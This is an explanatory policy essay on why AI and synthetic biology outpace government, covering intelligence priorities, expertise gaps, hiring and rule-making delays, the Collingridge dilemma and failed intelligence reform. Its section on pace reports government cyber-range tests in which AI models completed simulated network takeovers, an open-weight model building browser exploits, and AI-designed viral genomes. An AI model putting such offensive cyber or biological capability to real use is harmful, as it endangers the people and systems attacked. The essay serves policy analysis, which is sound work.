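# Why AI and synthetic biology outpace government, and the expertise gap between private developers and national security bodies

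## What is the problem, and which bodies does it concern?

On 28 February 2023 the heads of several research organisations testified to the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives. They included Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that has done research for the US government since the 1940s. He covered Russia, China, North Korea and Iran in one paragraph of his statement and devoted the rest to artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology. Matheny (2023), in *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, warned that both technologies posed grave security challenges for which the United States was unprepared, and made four claims about why they are hard for intelligence agencies in particular. His argument is a special case of the pacing problem, scholars' term for the tendency of technology to change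 faster than the laws and institutions that govern it.

Matheny knew the government side well. He had been an assistant director of national intelligence and had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops new technology for the US intelligence agencies. He had also worked on national security and science policy in the White House and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. According to The Cipher Brief's *Jason Matheny*, a profile from before his time at RAND, he was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had co-founded two biotechnology companies.

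He warned that new tools in synthetic biology could let a state, a group or one person construct novel viruses able to kill many millions of people, on purpose or by accident. He also warned that AI could produce disinformation on an unprecedented scale and new cyber weapons. At the time, ChatGPT had been public for three months and GPT-4 was two weeks from release. He thought both technologies could also transform medicine, manufacturing and energy. That is part of the difficulty, because a government that suppressed them would give up a great deal. He closed with six proposed reforms of the intelligence agencies, including finding hundreds of private-sector scientists and engineers who could obtain security clearances and advise the government.

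### The two technologies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier when Matheny spoke is now far behind it. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a letter, write software and answer a question about chemistry without being built separately for each task. Developers train such a model on huge amounts of text and other data, in data centres full of specialised chips, and then adjust its behaviour with further training. Universities and most government laboratories can't afford this, so the work is done by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States and Britain, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. When the US government wants to examine a new model before release, it generally has to ask the developer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has announced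 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to allow such examinations.

Synthetic biology uses engineering methods to design and build biological parts, systems or organisms. Kuiken (2023), in the Congressional Research Service report *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences*, uses the closely related term "engineering biology" for using systematic design tools to reprogram cells to do a specific job. In practice, a biologist designs a DNA sequence on a computer and orders the DNA from a company. They then put it into a yeast or bacterium, measure what the cell does, and revise the design. Researchers have used this method to make yeast produce a precursor of the malaria drug artemisinin.

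Synthetic biology is much more scattered than frontier AI. Universities, government institutes, drug companies and small start-ups all practise it, relying on commercial suppliers such as Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, and Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers cells for other firms. Ginkgo's chief executive testified at the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Growing Stakes* (2024), a hearing on the bioeconomy and national security. The two technologies also overlap, since biologists now use AI across much of their research, including the design work that Kuiken describes.

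### Matheny's four claims

In his written statement Matheny gave each claim a single sentence and attached no evidence, so they need some unpacking.

Matheny's first point was that commercial firms often drive the work in AI and synthetic biology, and that these firms frequently fall outside the priorities that direct US intelligence collection, meaning the gathering of information from secret or open sources. Agencies can therefore miss work that companies aren't hiding, and that many of them publish. US law restricts what intelligence agencies may collect about American citizens and companies, so the claim applies mostly to foreign firms. When Matheny proposed more collection, he had in mind companies and public bodies in authoritarian states.

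He said that both technologies typically outpace government policies and reforms of government organisations. A school, for example, may spend a year consulting parents about a rule on mobile phones and find, when it takes effect, that pupils have moved on to smart watches. Rewriting the rule is a change of policy. Giving a few teachers the standing job of keeping up with new gadgets is an organisational reform, and it may well take longer because somebody has to make time for it.

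Matheny said that the people able to assess AI and synthetic biology work mostly in the private sector. This puts government in roughly the position of someone buying an old house who needs to know whether the wiring is safe, when nearly every electrician in town works for the seller. The buyer can trust the seller's electrician, guess, or learn the trade. Matheny added that people with this expertise have also rarely been involved in national security. A scientist without a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation, may not be allowed to read the question that officials want answered.

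Matheny's last claim concerns signatures, the observable signs by which an intelligence agency recognises an activity. A missile silo on a satellite image is a good signature because hardly anybody builds one for any other reason. Matheny held that AI and synthetic biology are harder to interpret because they are dual use, meaning they can serve beneficial or harmful purposes, and the outward signs are much the same either way. Even when harm has plainly occurred, he added, an observer may be unable to tell whether it was deliberate or accidental.

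This ambiguity arises in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that the company Scale AI uses to test how models handle chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, explained that a chemist can use the same process to try to make a good material or a bad one. Someone who sees only the question therefore has little basis for telling which the chemist intends. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the set and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual use.

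### From a question to a briefing

Following one question through an intelligence agency helps show where such difficulties would matter. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* divides the work into five steps: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination.

A White House official might want to know whether a certain foreign company can make long strands of DNA without outside suppliers. The question becomes a requirement, and officers plan how to meet it. They collect information openly, from journals and patents, or secretly, from an informant or an intercepted message. Colleagues translate and sort what comes in. An analyst then judges what it means and how much confidence it deserves. In an older CIA account, *The Intelligence Cycle*, the finished analysis goes back to the policymaker whose question started the cycle, who decides whether to act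 on it.

Critics have long pointed out that real intelligence work is messier than this, with steps that overlap and run backwards. But the simple version shows that collection depends on requirements, which matters for Matheny's argument. If nobody has asked about a topic, agencies will tend to collect little on it, and analysts will have little to read.

Intelligence requirements compete for satellites, informants, analysts and money. The United States ranks them through the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* describes as perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing US intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets common priorities and rules for the US agencies, runs the framework. John Ratcliffe, then the director, signed its governing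 directive, ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, in January 2021. Under the directive, the President and the National Security Advisor determine the top tier of priorities. Cabinet secretaries and agency heads contribute proposals, and a senior government expert on each topic weighs them. Only the Director of National Intelligence can change a priority, and may do so at any time to deal with an emerging issue. Agencies mark their collection requirements and programmes of analysis with the framework's codes, and the ranking informs their budgets. The full ranking is classified, so outsiders cannot look up where AI or synthetic biology stands and need more indirect evidence to determine whether the framework misses commercial technology.

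### Agencies, regulators and testing bodies

The US intelligence community has 18 members. *Members of the IC*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), groups them as two independent agencies (ODNI and the CIA), nine parts of the Defense Department and seven parts of other departments. The CIA collects intelligence abroad, much of it from human sources, and analyses it. The National Security Agency intercepts communications and other signals. The Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign armed forces. The FBI, which is both a police force and an intelligence agency, deals with spies and terrorists at home. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* also lists some smaller offices that are particularly relevant to science, such as the one in the Department of Energy, which owns the national laboratories.

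Britain has fewer bodies. MI6 runs human sources abroad, roughly as the CIA does. GCHQ corresponds to the National Security Agency. MI5 covers threats at home, as the FBI does, but has no power of arrest. Defence Intelligence serves the Ministry of Defence. The nearest counterpart to ODNI's coordinating role is in the Cabinet Office, where the Joint Intelligence Committee agrees assessments for ministers and helps set priorities.

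Regulators, rather than these agencies, license products and write safety rules for companies, within the powers the legislature gives them. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a medicine made in engineered cells may go on sale, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive goods, including advanced chips and some laboratory equipment. In Britain the Health and Safety Executive oversees laboratory work with genetically modified organisms. Neither country has a single regulator for AI.

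Testing bodies are newer, and both governments created theirs after Matheny spoke. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center is part of NIST, within the U.S. Department of Commerce, which gave it the task of leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security. It works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government and houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks.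 IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises the review.

These bodies differ in what they can find out and what they can compel companies to do. An intelligence agency can collect information secretly abroad but cannot order a company to change a product. A regulator can order such changes but depends heavily on what companies file with it. A testing body may get access to an unreleased model if the developer agrees.

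In Washington, the roles of these bodies have started to overlap. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported in October that the Director of National Intelligence, a former federal prosecutor and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman, would also coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. About a week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, after what a White House official called coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

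### Speed, attention and expertise

People who complain that government has "fallen behind" a technology tend to treat three different gaps as one. For example, a foreign company might start selling a benchtop machine that makes DNA.

Perhaps no agency has a requirement that covers commercial laboratory equipment, so no analyst examines it. The Director of National Intelligence could close this gap in attention, at least formally, by changing a priority.

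The gap is one of expertise when an analyst does look, and reads everything the company has published, but cannot judge whether the machine's error rate would allow a buyer to assemble something as long as a viral genome. More reading may not help much, because part of what the agency needs is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. The agency has to hire or consult someone who has worked with such machines.

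Government can also fall behind because it acts slowly. An analyst might understand a machine well and get a report to the right official within a month, but the resulting export rule might take effect three years later, when two newer models are already on sale. A better analyst or giving the issue higher priority would not have closed this gap.

The gaps in attention, speed and expertise worsen one another. An agency with no biologists may have nobody to propose giving a biological topic higher priority, and slow hiring causes a shortage of experts. But the gaps concern different sets of institutions. The attention gap mainly concerns the intelligence agencies and the officials who direct them. The speed gap also involves legislatures and regulators, and the expertise gap affects every body named above, including testing bodies.

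Matheny's claim about signatures falls outside the three. An agency with the right priorities, excellent biologists and a quick legislature could still be unable to tell from a fermentation tank what its owner means to grow. If he was right, part of the difficulty lies in the technologies themselves, which limits how much institutional reform can help.

All four claims can be at least partly checked against nearly four years of events. Evidence that agencies were already following commercial laboratories closely before 2023 would count against the claim about priorities, and a law passed in time would count against the claim about speed. A government team that could assess a new model or organism without relying on its maker would weaken the claim about expertise. Reliable detection of misuse from outward signs would weaken the claim about signatures. Any of the claims may also hold for one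 technology but not the other, because few companies build frontier AI while many laboratories practise synthetic biology.

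## How much faster do the technologies move than government?

Matheny told the House committee that AI and synthetic biology outpace policy, but he gave no rates. Checking his claim requires comparing how long each technology takes to change by some amount with how long a government takes to hire a specialist, fund a programme or finish a rule. There are many recent figures for AI, but those for synthetic biology are patchier and mixed.

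### AI: chips, test scores and simulated break-ins

Computing power is the easiest part to count, because chips are physical goods and companies report sales. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) mentions some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

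The nine-month doubling time covers only new chips. Luke Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the surge of 2023. Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock grew 2.6-fold over the latest year measured, which also means doubling in about nine months. Nine months is therefore a fair current doubling time for both new chips and the total stock.

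Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch's database, estimates that the computation developers put into a single notable model has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About half of those models have no computation figure, including many of the newest, so the recent part of the trend is uncertain.

Test scores come closer to measuring what worries governments. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of small game-like worlds without instructions. People could solve every world, but the best models scored under 1%. In November ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up the same model scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The standard scores are the fairer comparison with March, because the adapted set-up adds human engineering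 to the model's own ability. By that comparison, scores rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months.

The British government runs its own tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network and requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

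The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that an OpenAI model soon completed the range too. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of Mythos finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also beat a second range, an industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

UK AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved the range in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with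 a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. The tests also still had no live defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. These limits matter for judging how dangerous the models would be in public use, but they do less to weaken the evidence on pace, because a weak network was a hard test in April and even a hardened network was not hard enough by December.

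UK AISI also estimates how quickly AI's cyber abilities are growing. It measures the length of cyber task, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete at a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate, for tasks completed 80% of the time, had dropped to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that newer models had since overtaken that projection. The rate depends on which tasks the testers choose and how long they let a model work, so it is less reliable than the chip count, but it suggests that chip sales understate the pace of progress.

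### Synthetic biology: cheap reading, slower writing

The cost of sequencing DNA fell very quickly and then levelled off. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost for one human genome at about $95 million in September 2001 and a little over $500 in May 2022. On average, the cost halved every 14 months, but most of the fall came in a few years after 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of fragments at once. Between late 2015 and 2022, the halving time was more than five years. Suppliers have since advertised lower prices (Ultima Genomics offered an $80 genome in 2025), but these exclude some of the labour and equipment costs that the institute counts.

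Writing DNA matters more to synthetic biology than reading it. The price of a made-to-order gene fell from several dollars per base pair, or letter, in the early 2000s to under ten cents by the late 2010s, which put an ordinary gene of a thousand letters below $100. List prices then barely moved for years, so a forecast made in 2017 by extending the earlier decline would have wrongly put today's price near zero.

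Design has moved much faster. In November 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. Biologists had worked on the problem for 50 years. By July 2022 the company had released predicted structures for some 200 million proteins. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, software that proposes new proteins to fit a shape or target a biologist specifies. Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford then trained models on DNA. They trained Evo 2, released in February 2025, on trillions of letters of DNA from across the living world, but left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. In September 2025 a team from the same institutions reported using such models to design whole genomes for a virus that infects only bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs in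 the laboratory, and 16 worked.

That team started from a virus called ΦX174, a benchmark in the field for half a century. Frederick Sanger's group sequenced its genome of roughly 5,400 letters in 1977, and Craig Venter's group built it from synthetic DNA in 2003. Although ΦX174's genome is about as small as genomes get, it took another 22 years before anyone used AI to design working relatives of the virus. An international project to rebuild the yeast genome, which has 12 million letters, completed its last chromosome in January 2025 after well over a decade. These long timelines are a reason to doubt that biology will advance as quickly as AI.

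Part of the explanation is that a biologist waits a week or more for DNA to arrive and longer for the cells to grow, and the result usually doesn't do what the computer predicted. GPT-6.2 Astra could have attempted Zero Energy several times before the DNA arrived. Scaling up takes even longer. The artemisinin yeast took nearly ten years to go from a large grant in 2004 to industrial production in 2013.

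### How long government takes

The average federal hire took 101 days in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Office of Personnel Management (OPM) data cited by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In May 2025, OPM told agencies to cut this to under 80 days and report progress monthly.

Many recruits must also wait for a security clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most of the government's background investigations, was taking an average of about eight months per top-secret case in 2025. In 2004, Congress set a goal of averaging 60 days for the fastest 90% of cases.

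Getting money for a new team takes even longer. Agencies start preparing their budget requests in the spring, about 18 months before the fiscal year begins on 1 October. The Defense Department starts at least two years ahead. Congress often passes its spending bills late, which can delay new programmes further.

Regulations are the slowest. A major rule, broadly one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, normally needs a published proposal, public comment, White House review and a final text, and then takes effect after 60 days. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 16 significant rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The sample is small and old, so four years is only a rough guide.

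### What a delay costs

Suppose that some quantity doubles every *d* months and a government takes *T* months to respond. The quantity doubles *T/d* times during the wait, so it grows by a factor of

2^(*T/d*).

With a doubling time of nine months, an 18-month delay allows fourfold growth and a 27-month delay allows eightfold growth. The longer delay is realistic, since an agency could wait 18 months for a budget and then need another nine to recruit and clear a specialist.

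The table applies the formula to each of the government's durations, first at the nine-month rate for chips and then at UK AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks.

| Step | Approximate delay | Growth if doubling takes 9 months | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average federal hire | 101 days | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| Top-secret clearance | 8 months | 1.9× | 3.3× |
| Budget request to start of fiscal year | 18 months | 4× | 14× |
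| Budget, then a cleared hire | 27 months | 8× | 54× |
| Significant rule | 4 years | 40× | about 1,200× |

The figure in the bottom right-hand corner shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that a rate measured over little more than a year will hold for four. The top row is more useful. Hiring is the delay that officials complain about most, but it adds fairly little on its own. Cutting it from 101 days to 80 would spare the government about 5% of growth at the nine-month rate, while shortening the budget cycle by six months would spare it about 37%.

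### Where the arithmetic misleads

An eightfold increase in compute does not mean that AI has become eight times as capable or dangerous. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.05, so eight times the compute lowers the error by only about 10%. Most chips are also used to serve customers and run experiments rather than to train one enormous model.

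Underestimating the pace of AI is at least as easy as overestimating it. Small reductions in prediction error have brought large changes in what models can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times in the year when raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Abilities can also appear suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, and an official could not have predicted when that would happen from a smooth doubling curve.

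Delay also matters because capabilities spread. In 2025 UK AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months. Its later tests found a narrower gap, though it cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps in capability. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which one such model, GLM 5.3, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. If a rule on some frontier ability takes 18 months, people may be able to download a model with that ability before the rule takes effect.

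How much harm a delay does depends on what the government is trying to do. A rule based on a fixed number goes out of date faster than a duty to report accidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If the threshold were still in force, it would now be far below the frontier. The highest estimate in Our World in Data's collection is about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations, for GPT-6 Astra.

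Governments can also act within days. On 9 April 2025, US officials told the chip maker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 AI chip to China, without first publishing a proposal or holding a comment period. The government agreed to allow sales again that July, so the quick decision did not last. Testing can be quick too. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November 2026, as Constantin reports, and published the results on 1 December. Building the test took five months, and it can no longer separate the two strongest models tested on it.

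For AI, Matheny was right about anything that needs a new budget or a major rule. Chip capacity doubles at least twice before either is finished, and the models officials had in mind when they began will be obsolete by then. He was less right about tests and direct orders, which a government can complete between one model and the next if it already has the staff and legal power.

His claim is harder to defend for synthetic biology as a whole. It fits the design software, which improves along with AI and is increasingly the same software. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using general language models almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. But the claim fits laboratory work poorly, since the price of writing DNA stayed nearly flat for at least as long as a typical major rule takes to complete, and large genome projects have outlasted several presidencies.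 American guidance on screening DNA orders went unrevised from 2010 to 2023, and the speed of biology can explain only part of that lag.

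## Why do policy and organisational reform fall behind?

Slow hiring and slow rule-making explain some of the lag, but not why officials keep procedures they know are slow, or why an obvious fault can stay in the rules for a decade. Scholars have proposed several mechanisms, some involving technology and others government, and each fits some cases much better than others.

### Too early to know, too late to change

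David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of this lag in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are while they can still change the technology, which is seldom possible. Early in a technology's development, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

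*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time both problems were obvious, other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too. Better forecasting can help only so much because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, early designs are still changing and many effects appear only once people use a technology on a large scale.

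AI changed while European legislators were still drafting a law on it. The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by use, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on such models to the unfinished law. AI can also quickly become hard to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), people copy them and no government can recall the copies.

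Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma and neglect Collingridge's remedies. He advised governments to prefer decisions that they can correct quickly and cheaply, to keep several technical options open, and to watch for entrenchment. Genetic engineering is a fair example. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree limits on splicing DNA between species, a technique whose risks nobody knew. The US National Institutes of Health turned the limits into guidelines the next year. In 1978 it began relaxing them, which it could do without asking Congress, as the work came to look safer than people had feared.

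Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and a government that truly cannot foresee the harm cannot tell how much to spend. In 1908 nobody had the means or a reason to monitor air pollution. But he points out that ignorance is rarely complete. Someone planning an electric car in 1990 could predict far more than a car maker in 1908. Similarly, in 2023 Matheny could already name novel viruses and new cyber weapons as the dangers of the technologies that worried him, though he couldn't say when they would arrive. Collingridge's dilemma is a weaker excuse for officials who know roughly what to look for.

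### Fixed rules and slow procedure

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, did much to establish the pacing problem as a subject. In his account, technology is speeding up while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) describes gridlocked legislatures, "ossified" regulation and very slow courts. As a result, he argued, obsolete rules govern some problems and nobody meaningfully oversees others.

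American rule-making is called "ossified" because Congress, presidents and judges have added steps to it over several decades, such as economic analysis and closer review in court. Each step was added for a reason, but *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how together they have led agencies to avoid making rules and to rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which get less public scrutiny. An agency that has spent years on a rule also has good reason not to reopen it.

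*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a collection on the pacing problem, includes Marchant's example of ozone regulation. In 1990 Congress tied the deadlines for cleaning up smoggy areas to one particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising that standard. In 1997 the agency changed from a one-hour to an eight-hour measure, and the deadlines no longer fitted. The Supreme Court told the agency in 2001 to find a reasonable way to reconcile the deadlines with the new standard. The agency issued a rule in 2004, but an appeals court struck down parts of it in 2006.

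The drafters in this case failed to provide for a change they had ordered themselves; they were not overtaken by technology. That fault is different from slowness and easier to avoid. Marchant's claim about acceleration has also held up only in part. He counted DNA synthesis among the fields improving exponentially, but the price of made-to-order genes has since gone years at a time without falling.

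### Lists and numbers

Regulators like lists and numerical limits because both they and the companies can tell whether a rule applies. The United States keeps a list of "select agents", dangerous pathogens and toxins that a laboratory may hold only if it registers and meets security rules. Adding an agent to the list requires a new regulation. The health department did not add the SARS coronavirus, which caused an epidemic in 2002 and 2003, until 2012.

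A list can also stop working when techniques change. From 1987 the US Department of Agriculture regulated an engineered plant if the plant, the source of its new DNA or the organism that carried the DNA in was on a list of plant pests. This covered most engineered crops, because engineers commonly used a plant-infecting bacterium as the carrier. Gene editing made the bacterium unnecessary. In 2016 the department told a scientist at Pennsylvania State University that his mushroom, edited to brown more slowly, fell outside the rules. The mushroom was probably harmless, but a riskier organism made the same way would also have been exempt. The department replaced the rules in 2020, but a federal court struck down the replacement in December 2024, and the 1987 approach returned.

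For AI, the usual number is training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer knows the figure before release, which is a real advantage. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why it may say less and less about what people can do with a model. They describe three ways to get more out of a model without improving the model itself:

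- *Inference gain.* Users give the model more computation while it works on a problem. With one such technique, a small open-weight model from Alibaba matched a larger OpenAI reasoning model.
- *Systems gain.* Engineers surround the model with tools, instructions and other copies of itself. Google's Big Sleep, which joins a language model to a code browser and a debugger, found a software flaw that nobody had known about.
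- *Asset gain.* Somebody combines the model with things its developer doesn't have, such as classified data or unpublished research on pathogens.

Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. If that held for some dangerous task, a model trained with 10^23 calculations could do the task as well as one trained with 10^26. The European limit is 10^25, so the smaller model would stay well below it and nobody would have broken the rule. At the frontier, GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score on an adapted set-up and a lower score on the standard one. Its training was the same in both cases, so the gain came from the system around the model.

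Goemans and colleagues raise a good objection to their own argument, which is that the model is still the best place to intervene because the most impressive systems run on frontier or near-frontier models. They answer that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach dangerous abilities, even if the best results still need the best model. They would keep rules on models and add duties for companies that build systems or rent out computing power. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might welcome sharing the burden, but the technical point doesn't depend on who makes it. Compute thresholds are a decent way to decide which developers to question, but they measure danger poorly.

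Officials can write broader rules instead. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) illustrates the choice with a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban would cover a silent, harmless "bubble car" and might miss a noisy one that hovers. A ban on disturbing other visitors would fit the purpose better, but drivers and judges would have to decide what counts as disturbance. For AI or biology, these decisions would require experts, and government is short of them.

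### Vetoes and divided jurisdiction

A rule can take years to become law even when nearly everyone agrees on it. Bennett Moses discusses a gap in the Americans with Disabilities Act, which protects people with an existing impairment but probably not a healthy person whose genetic test shows a risk of later disease. Members of Congress began introducing bills to close the gap in 1995. The Senate passed one by 95 votes to 0 in 2003 and another by 98 to 0 in 2005, but the House of Representatives passed neither. The House finally voted on a bill in 2007, passing it by 420 to 3, and a version became law the next year.

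A bill needs committee approval, majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature, and the lack of just one is usually enough to stop it. Suppose there are six such steps and a popular bill has an 80% chance of passing each, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all six is 0.8^6, or about 26%.

Compromise also affects the reforms that pass. Zegart (2007), in *Spying Blind*, points out that a new agency's opponents get to help design it. When Congress set up the CIA in 1947, the departments of State, Justice, War and Navy successfully fought to strip it of power over their own intelligence offices. For decades afterwards, its director was responsible for coordinating every intelligence agency but controlled less than a fifth of the intelligence budget.

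Oversight of genetic engineering is similarly divided. Since 1986 the Food and Drug Administration, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency have shared it under statutes Congress wrote for other purposes. With AI, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies have argued over who should test it.

A regulatory delay hurts different parties depending on what is legal in the meantime. AquaBounty, which engineered a fast-growing salmon, approached the Food and Drug Administration in 1995 and won approval in 2015. Congress then used a clause in a spending bill to keep the fish off the American market until 2019. AquaBounty could not sell the salmon without permission, so the delay hurt the company. An AI developer in the United States generally needs no licence to release a model, so models will come out even if Congress takes 20 years to act on AI.

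### Why agencies don't reform themselves

An agency can change a good deal without new legislation, yet American intelligence agencies changed little between the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Amy Zegart, a political scientist, studied why. She took the 340 recommendations about the intelligence agencies from the twelve major unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001, and checked what had become of each one before the attacks.

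| Outcome by 11 September 2001 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully carried out | 35 | 10% |
| Partly carried out | 30 | 9% |
| Carried out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Some of the 35 successes were only calls for further study. The advice was also fairly consistent, with 84% of it concerning staffing and information-sharing, coordination between agencies, priorities, or human sources. Ten of the twelve studies found that officials paid too little attention to setting priorities, and Matheny said something similar about commercial technology two decades later.

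Zegart explains the failure partly by how large organisations work. People get attached to routines, and specialised units lose sight of each other's work. In the summer of 2001, FBI agents in Phoenix, Minneapolis and New York each had a clue to the September 11 plot, and none of them knew about the others' cases. She also points to the incentives of politicians and officials. Presidents don't win elections by fixing the CIA's personnel system, members of Congress gain little with voters for trying, and each agency guards its independence. Reformers who overcome these obstacles and need a new law then face people who can veto it.

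Even a determined director could fail to reform the agencies. In the late 1990s George Tenet, who led both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, ordered that officers serve a tour in another agency before promotion to senior rank, but every agency, including the CIA, ignored the order.

Companies also struggle to change, but new ones replace them. Of 5.5 million American businesses that the Census Bureau tracked in 1990, 31% no longer existed four years later. Zegart contrasts this with Herbert Kaufman's finding that 85% of a sample of government agencies from 1923 still existed in 1973. The AI industry also renews itself through new companies such as Anthropic, a leading developer founded in 2021. No one will found a competitor to the CIA, so the existing agency has to change how it works.

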